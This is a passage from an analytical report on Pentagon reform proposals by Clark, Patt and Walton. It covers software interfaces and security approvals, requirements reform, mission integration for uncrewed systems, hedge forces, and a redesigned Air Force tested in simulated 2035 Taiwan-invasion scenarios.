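Mosaic warfare depends most on the third principle. Suppose a drone's radar finds an enemy ship, and a missile boat from another manufacturer is within range. The boat's software has to request the ship's position in a form that the drone accepts and interpret the reply. If the government controls both interfaces, it can hire any competent firm to write the software that connects the two, but if the drone's manufacturer controls them, the manufacturer can refuse, delay or charge heavily.

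Weiss and Patt say that joining military systems is more like an organ transplant than playing with building blocks. Good interfaces make systems easier to join, but someone still has to choose sensible boundaries between the parts. Congress already requires open interfaces by law, but Patt testified that programs seldom use the law well and that the Pentagon had never created the shared interface libraries Congress called for in the defense act for 2021.

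Weiss and Patt also want the Pentagon to give software, data and AI equal weight. Software produces the data that engineers use to train an AI model, and the model is useless until they build it into software. The planning software in the 2020 study would need this cycle, because its predictions would become outdated if it couldn't learn from recent fighting.

### Security approval

Before a military unit can use software, an official has to grant an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision that the security risks are acceptable. Patt testified that this can take months or years, and that a company can spend $1 million on it. Other programs and military services often don't accept the ATO, so the company has to start again. The expense also protects companies that already have an ATO from new competitors.

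*Too Critical to Fail* recommends continuous ATOs across the department, "reciprocity" (one office's acceptance of another's approval) and a central store for the paperwork. Patt also thinks the Pentagon lacks the technical staff to judge what it buys. He proposes bringing in experts for limited terms, as DARPA does, and giving them real authority. He thinks the department needs a few excellent technical leaders more than large numbers of government coders. Later that month he made a similar case in *Compiling Advantage*, written with Ellen Lord, a former under secretary of defense who had testified beside him.

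Patt could point to some progress. In fiscal year 2023 a Navy office installed software from a major program on a ship over the air for the first time, and sent the ship an update a few weeks later.

#### The case for going slowly

Richard Murray, a Caltech engineer who co-chaired a 2019 Pentagon advisory study on software, broadly agreed with Patt at the hearing but said that flight-control code is "not something you should be changing every day." A bad update to flight controls can destroy an aircraft, not just cause delays as it would in a logistics program.

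Security reviewers have a similar concern. In *Outpaced*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) says insecure software is as dangerous as software that can't adapt. Carroll wants faster approval but opposes an earlier proposal to skip the initial review, because no financial penalty can undo the loss of sensitive data. Carroll would also exclude nuclear command systems, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines from automatic reciprocity.

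An ATO covers the people, procedures and mission as well as the program, so the same software may carry different risks in another unit. Reciprocity therefore takes more than sharing paperwork. A fast delivery system is also an attractive target, because an attacker who gets inside could send malicious code to every unit the system serves.

Earlier in the hearing, Patt argued that officials "forget the risk of not updating the software." He wants one manager to be responsible for both developing a program and the risk of using it, as in the Navy offices he praised. That manager would have to weigh a possible security flaw against the danger of sending people to fight with an outdated system. Weiss and Patt add that bugs appear even after successful operational testing, so a long review can't replace the ability to fix them.

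This argument is strong for mission planning, jamming and communications, where an enemy's changes can make old software useless. It is much weaker for flight controls, which don't need to change every time an enemy alters a radar.

#### Reform since 2025

In September 2025 the Pentagon began to replace the framework behind the ATO. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes the new model as more automated, with continuous monitoring. The DoD CIO's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, lists reciprocity as one of its principles. On paper, the Pentagon has therefore accepted much of what Patt asked for. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to authorization as operational risks.

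Practice has changed less. Carroll found in August 2026 that the ATO was still a major obstacle, that reforms had barely touched the first half of the process, and that reciprocity had fallen short. Carroll also searched public and internal government sources for baseline data on how long approvals take and found none. Without such data, it is hard to test Patt's estimate of the delay or show that the new system is faster.

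### Requirements and money

Weiss and Patt blame many software problems on a "predilection for prediction." The Pentagon's budget process fixes major decisions roughly eight years ahead, and officials may settle a system's technical requirements a decade or more before troops receive it. That can work for a ship's hull, but nobody can predict a ship's software needs that far ahead.

Bill Greenwalt and Patt took this argument further in their February 2025 paper *Required to Fail*. They criticized the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which a council of senior officers reviewed what the services wanted to buy. Their advice was "Burn it down," according to Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir.

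On August 20, 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The services now set their own requirements, and the council ranks the most important operational problems each year. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) explains that a new board decides which of those problems should get new money and which existing programs should change or, rarely, end. In November Hegseth issued three more memos, on acquisition, joint requirements and arms sales, according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025).

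Sankar credits Greenwalt and Patt with the result. The timing fits, but his company, Palantir, sells software to the Pentagon, and others were asking for similar changes. In March 2025 an Atlantic Council commission had recommended exempting most software from JCIDS. Its final report, *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), also supports shared interfaces and temporary appointments for software engineers.

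The commission differs from Patt mainly in emphasis. It would make commercial software the default and require officials to justify anything custom-built, whereas Weiss and Patt would try outsourcing first only where a program can measure the service it needs. The commission also puts more weight on modern simulation and testing facilities, which could speed up testing without making it less thorough.

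Patt and the commission both want to loosen the rules on software funding. Congress funds development and maintenance separately, but a single patch often includes both. In fiscal year 2023, one program was delayed because financial managers and lawyers spent considerable time working out which parts of a patch were upgrades and which were maintenance. Patt praised a pilot scheme that gave software its own budget category. The commission would end the pilots and let programs pay for software from any of the main budget categories.

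The commission interviewed more than 70 people, but its agreement with Patt is not fully independent support. Lord and Schadlow were commissioners, and executives from Lockheed Martin and several software companies also took part.

Abolishing JCIDS could also work against Patt's larger aim. If each service sets its own requirements, it may buy systems that suit its own needs but don't connect easily to the other services' systems. The Pentagon is setting up a "mission engineering and integration" office alongside the new board, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform*. Recombination would get easier only if that office or another persuaded the services to open their interfaces to one another.

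## Bringing uncrewed systems into the force and redesigning the Air Force

Open interfaces make it easier to connect uncrewed systems to the rest of a force, but a service still has to decide how to use those systems. In *Unalone and Unafraid* (2023), a Hudson report that takes its examples from the Navy, Patt and Clark argue that the Pentagon would get results sooner by changing its tactics to suit machines that are already available than by developing new machines to suit its existing tactics, as it does now.

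### Why uncrewed systems need numbers and partners

Patt and Clark value uncrewed systems mainly for the variety they add. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) plans to win by breaking the links that hold an opposing force together, which is easier if that force relies on a few familiar effects chains.

A small uncrewed fleet can't add much variety to the force. Suppose the Navy had six uncrewed boats in the western Pacific. If it sent four to watch a strait and lost the other two, it would have none left for other tasks. A fleet large enough for several tasks and a long war has to be cheap, so Patt and Clark would leave out most self-defense equipment and give each vehicle only a few functions.

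Like the disaggregated ships in the 2020 study, such vehicles would have to work in groups. American forces already have trouble combining their units, both within and between services. Patt and Clark expect the services to use each uncrewed vehicle only to replace a crewed one in an existing job, unless they develop a routine way of assembling such groups.

### Mission integration

The Pentagon's usual method, systems engineering, starts from a service's long-term goals. Officials work out what a future system must do, and engineers then develop it. Patt and Clark think this method assumes that the United States has plenty of time and a large technological lead, and they think neither will last in the competition with China. Their alternative, mission integration, starts from a problem that a regional commander has now and looks for tactics that could solve it with available equipment.

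They take the idea from commercial manufacturing and distribution, where firms adopt robots fastest by changing the workflow instead of building robots to replace people in the old one. A warehouse worker, for example, may walk to a shelf, pick out an item and carry it to the packing table. A robot that did the whole job would have to recognize and grasp thousands of different objects. If the firm splits the job so that people pick the items and self-driving carts carry them, the carts only have to drive. Patt had sold roughly that kind of cart at Vecna Robotics.

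Similarly, a navy may wait decades for an uncrewed destroyer, but small boats that report what they detect to a distant destroyer could be in use much sooner. The comparison is limited because a warehouse manager finds out within weeks whether a new workflow moves more boxes, while a navy may not learn whether a tactic works until it is at war.

Patt and Clark divide mission integration into six functions. If a commander in the Pacific kept losing track of ships in a busy strait, they would work roughly like this:

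1. Problem definition: staff work with the commander to pin down which ships matter and how quickly the commander needs to know about them.
2. Solution development and experimentation: they try different tactics with drones, boats and sensors that are already in service or on sale.
3. Material procurement: they obtain enough vehicles for the trials and for a first small unit.
4. Digital integration: engineers get the software of the vehicles, sensors and command post to work together.
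5. Resourcing and requirements: officials fund the work and, if the trials succeed, formally confirm the requirement so that the service can buy more.
6. Operational refinement: units use the new combination in the field and report what needs to change.

The formal requirement comes after a successful trial, whereas a traditional program begins with one. Patt and Clark propose an innovation office to run the process, with money from several budget categories and a say in validating requirements. Other new managers would control the government's software interfaces and oversee software factories, where suppliers would have to show that their products could connect to the rest of the system.

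The services would keep systems engineering for crewed ships and other large investments. That seems sensible, since experimenting with existing boats will not produce a new submarine, but systems engineering and experimentation would probably compete for money.

### Hedge forces

In Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), Clark and Patt applied this problem-by-problem approach to the size and shape of the whole military. They proposed small, specialized "hedge forces" for a few very dangerous situations, which would let the Pentagon keep the troops, amphibious ships and aircraft that would do little to stop an invasion of Taiwan but are essential elsewhere.

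Patt and Clark's main example was the uncrewed "mobile minefield" off Taiwan. Their *Use “Hedge Forces” to Break the Pentagon’s Force-Structure Death Spiral* estimates that buying and owning such a force would cost about as much as two of the Navy's planned destroyers or one planned attack submarine. Seapower (2025) published a related argument that the Navy as a whole should move complexity out of individual ships and into the kill chains between them.

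Hudson also studied a prototype called the Taiwan Bulwark Activation Force. Its small launchers attacked the ships and aircraft carrying the invasion force, while bombers and submarines concentrated on the warships protecting them. Most American surface ships and tactical aircraft joined later. Clark and Patt report in *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World* (2025) that this cut projected American losses from "as high as 90 percent" to 18 percent. The first figure is the top of a range, so the typical improvement may have been smaller.

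Clark and Patt support specialization with data on past deployments. From 1943 to 2010, American air forces fought at peak intensity only about 5 percent of the time, so they would size the main force for the other 95 percent. But time is a poor measure of importance, since the 5 percent includes the worst fighting of the Second World War. The hedge force is supposed to cover the risk of such fighting, so it has to work the first time. It might also help little if China blockaded Taiwan instead of invading.

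### A new design for the Air Force

*Flipping the Script* (Walton and Patt, 2026) builds on the hedge force to propose a plan for the whole Air Force. It starts from the vulnerability of airfields, where missiles can destroy even advanced fighters while they are parked. In war games that Mark Cancian led at CSIS, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft in a war with China, about 90 percent of them on the ground.

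Walton and Patt take the three-part structure of their plan from the Air Force's "One Force" design, a summary of which the service published in 2024. That design distinguished forces that can fight under constant missile attack, forces that strike from a distance and forces for general use. Walton and Patt call these the Edge, Pulsed and Core Forces and propose what each should contain. They also add two supporting efforts, one to protect airfields and one to disrupt China's sensors and command.

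#### The Edge Force

The Edge Force, which did not exist when they wrote, would consist mostly of truck-mounted weapons and sensors in places such as Okinawa and the Philippines, and could fight without a runway.

Each squadron would attack an invasion fleet with about ten trucks, each carrying at least five drones similar to the Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine. Three squadrons could launch 150 armed drones at once, or 100 accompanied by decoys and jammers. The drones would fly to areas commanders had designated and attack ships there autonomously. Walton and Patt expect the PLA to shoot down many of them, but its defenders would use up missiles and might have to leave their positions to reload, which would help heavier weapons from bombers get through.

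The plan depends on the drones being cheap. Walton and Patt assume each drone would cost $125,000, so 1,000 would cost $125 million, a little more than one fighter. If the price tripled, the same money would still buy 333 drones, compared with about 38 of the Air Force's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles. Each missile is far more capable than a drone, so the comparison is a better guide to how many targets the enemy would face than to how much damage it would suffer.

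Balloons in the stratosphere would use infrared sensors and radio receivers to watch for aircraft. Walton and Patt estimate that the Air Force could buy 75 working balloons, 150 decoys and the equipment to launch them for about $450 million, the price of one large radar aircraft. Keeping one balloon in position would take at least three, and each might detect its targets only part of the time, so Walton and Patt want both balloons and radar aircraft. Clark and Patt had earlier advised against buying the E-7, the planned new radar aircraft, which they priced at $1 billion each.

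The Edge Force would also have surface-to-air missiles with a range of 500 to perhaps 1,000 nautical miles, compared with about 200 for the current SM-6. It would use them mainly against radar aircraft, bombers and transports. To stay hidden, the launchers would mostly keep their radars off and get target data from satellites, aircraft or balloons. Each shot would depend on a long kill chain that the PLA could try to jam.

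Hiding may not be enough to protect the Edge Force. In 2025 Israeli forces successfully attacked defended missile launchers in Iran, and Walton and Patt think the PLA could do this as well or better. They accept that much of the Edge Force might not survive the start of a war, but expect it to give other forces time to arrive.

#### The Pulsed Force

The Pulsed Force consists mainly of bombers, along with nuclear missiles for deterrence. Bombers would attack in waves of different sizes at irregular intervals. Small groups might take off from many airfields, wait in the air, and join up when a commander saw an opening. That would make an attack harder to predict, but waiting uses fuel and reduces the number of missions each bomber can fly. The 2025 raid on Iran's nuclear sites used only seven B-2 bombers but needed dozens of refueling tankers, many of them probably for the escorts.

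Better airfields would also let the bombers fly more sorties. Walton and Patt calculate that 50 of the new B-21s, flying only from distant bases, could fly about 31 sorties a day. If some used well-defended bases closer to China, the same fleet could fly about 45. To match that from distant bases alone, the Air Force would need 71 bombers, which would cost about $15 billion more and take two to three more years to produce.

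#### The Core Force

Fighters, tankers, transports and most other existing aircraft belong to the Core Force. Walton and Patt would retire its outdated fighters, attack aircraft and support aircraft to help pay for the new design. They would still keep a moderate number of aircraft near China, because if Chinese pilots faced only trucks and distant bombers, they could wait for the Edge Force to run out of missiles, then fly close to American bases and drop large numbers of cheaper bombs.

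Clark and Patt had put more weight on holding fighters back. They used a simple computer model to compare two ways of defending Taiwan. When tactical aircraft rushed forward at once, about 60 percent of the invasion fleet survived. When most of them waited for the edge and pulse forces to weaken China's defenses, only one of nearly 300 ships remained, and it was damaged. They presented this as a comparison of concepts, not a prediction of losses, and the model left out much of what the Navy would contribute.

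#### Airfields and enemy sensors

Walton and Patt's "Resilient Airfields" would have hardened shelters, protected fuel tanks, repair crews, decoys and missile defenses. No base can be invulnerable, so the aim is to make China use more missiles on each one. They would rather protect a limited number of important sites properly than make small improvements everywhere.

The Air Force can't do this alone, because the Army provides most of the missile defense for airfields and other agencies help deliver the fuel. If those gaps remain, Walton and Patt write, "it is reasonable to expect defeat in a major war," whatever the Air Force changes.

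Walton and Patt also want the Air Force to jam, deceive and otherwise degrade China's sensors and command systems. This part of the plan is the closest to the original theory of decision-centric warfare. They call it essential but don't describe in detail how it would work or how much it would achieve.

### The simulated invasion of 2035

Walton and Patt tested four versions of the Air Force in simulations of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan around 2035. Each version used 40 airfields across the Pacific and the contiguous United States. The Baseline force followed current plans. The "More" force had nearly 500 extra aircraft, more weapons and better readiness. The "Balanced" force spent a similar amount of extra money on the new design, with some of it going to munitions and readiness. The budget-neutral force adopted the most effective parts of that design and paid for them by fielding about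 200 fewer aircraft than the Baseline.

| | Baseline | More | Balanced | Budget-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost over a decade | $0 | About $100 billion | About $100 billion | About $0 |
| Invasion denied | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese amphibious lifts (322 needed) | 380 | 341 | 139 | 205 |
| US aircraft destroyed | 14% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Chinese aircraft destroyed | 1% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
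| Airfields usable by fighters at the end | 45% | 35% | 95% | 75% |
| Refueling needs met | 80% | 51% | 149% | 93% |
| Mean effects chains available | 715 | 896 | 2,631 | 1,148 |

The extra aircraft in the More force achieved little because many never got to fight. Most American losses happened on the ground, and the tankers could meet only about half of the larger fleet's refueling needs. The Balanced force kept nearly all its airfields open and had spare tanker capacity.

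The number of effects chains is a less direct explanation because, like the complexity score in the 2020 wargames, it measures how many combinations are possible, not how they affect the enemy.

The budget-neutral force is better evidence for Patt's general argument than the Balanced force, because extra money can't explain its success. On average it could take 725 shots at ships, aircraft and other targets, compared with 726 for the More force. Yet it stopped the invasion, which suggests that the kind of weapon and its starting position mattered more than the number of shots. But it lost 13 percent of its aircraft and would have had fewer left for a long war than the Baseline force.

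The yes-or-no result also makes the More force look worse than it was. The simulation counted a landing as successful at 322 lifts, or shiploads, and the More force let through 341, only 6 percent more. A slightly higher threshold, or somewhat stronger resistance by Taiwan, could have turned its defeat into a success. The Balanced force was so far below the threshold that a small change would not have affected its result.

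Because the four forces differ in many ways at once, these totals can't show how much each change contributed. None of the four combined the 500 extra aircraft with the Balanced design's airfield protection, so the test was not entirely fair to the conventional alternative. The new design also depends on weapons that the Air Force doesn't have yet, whose prices are partly guesses, and on allies letting it station launchers on their territory. A simulation can't predict whether Japan or the Philippines would agree to that in a crisis.

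### The case for a larger conventional Air Force

Supporters of conventional airpower think the Air Force is weak because the government shrank it and let its fleet age. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the decline to the early 1990s, when the Pentagon retired aircraft early and largely stopped modernizing a service that had just won the air campaign in the Gulf War. On this view, victory still depends on fighters that can control the sky, and the remedy is to pay for enough of them.

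Walton and Patt's own figures give this argument some support. For fiscal year 2026 the Department of the Air Force proposed to retire 340 aircraft and buy 76. Only 54 percent of the Air Force's aircraft are available to fly, and its combat pilots get less than half the flying hours of their Cold War predecessors. In the CSIS games, American and allied forces consistently defeated an invasion with conventional aircraft, although with very heavy losses.

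Walton and Patt reply that expanding the fleet would mean trying to outnumber China near its own coast, a contest they expect China to win. The extra aircraft would also need more pilots and maintenance crews, and the service is already short of both. The PLA has spent years preparing to defeat this kind of force, so more of the same aircraft would not present it with a new problem.

Another objection is that ground-launched missiles fall outside the Air Force's role, but the service operated truck-launched nuclear cruise missiles in Europe in the 1980s. Walton and Patt argue that this worked because the launchers were part of the service's wider targeting and command system. A program with Germany for a ground-launched drone that would attack radars was less successful. The American side canceled it after its supporters failed to win over fighter pilots or explain to Congress how it fit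 with the rest of the force. The Edge Force could face the same problems, particularly if the Air Force retired fighters to pay for it.

The disagreement is partly about how well the Air Force can protect its bases. Walton and Patt believe hardened shelters and missile defenses could keep many aircraft fighting under attack, and they cite an estimate that forward airfields can sustain three to five times as much airpower in position as distant ones. If they are right, a somewhat larger conventional fleet with good shelters might do much better than the More force did.

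### What the Pentagon has done

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of uncrewed systems. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks emphasized existing technology and current military problems, as *Unalone and Unafraid* had. Clark and Patt welcomed the initiative but warned that earlier uncrewed programs had shrunk or ended because they were too ambitious and poorly integrated with other forces. That October, Clark (2023) told a House subcommittee that officials had revealed little about Replicator beyond its basic aim. A target number of drones doesn't specify what commanders would combine them with or why, which is the central question of mission integration.

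Early in 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take charge of American forces in the Pacific, proposed turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of uncrewed systems. Clark and Patt described his idea as similar to their hedge force.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the services' use of autonomous and robotic systems. It will have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized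 in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

Hegseth wants troops, engineers and entrepreneurs to work together in short cycles, with funding decisions made closer to frontline units. Mission integration similarly links experiments with purchasing. But Hegseth presented the command as a lesson from Ukraine, and there is no sign that he took the idea from Patt or Clark.

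The organization also differs from what Patt and Clark proposed. They wanted an innovation office and new managers within existing organizations to work on particular commanders' problems, using crewed and uncrewed systems together. The Pentagon is instead building a command around one type of technology. That could give drones a powerful advocate and their operators a proper career, but it could also separate them from the crewed ships and aircraft they need to work with. The service components might reduce that risk.

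Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, now lead a team called Project Agincourt that is preparing for the command. The command still needs legislation from Congress, and the Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 1, 2027.
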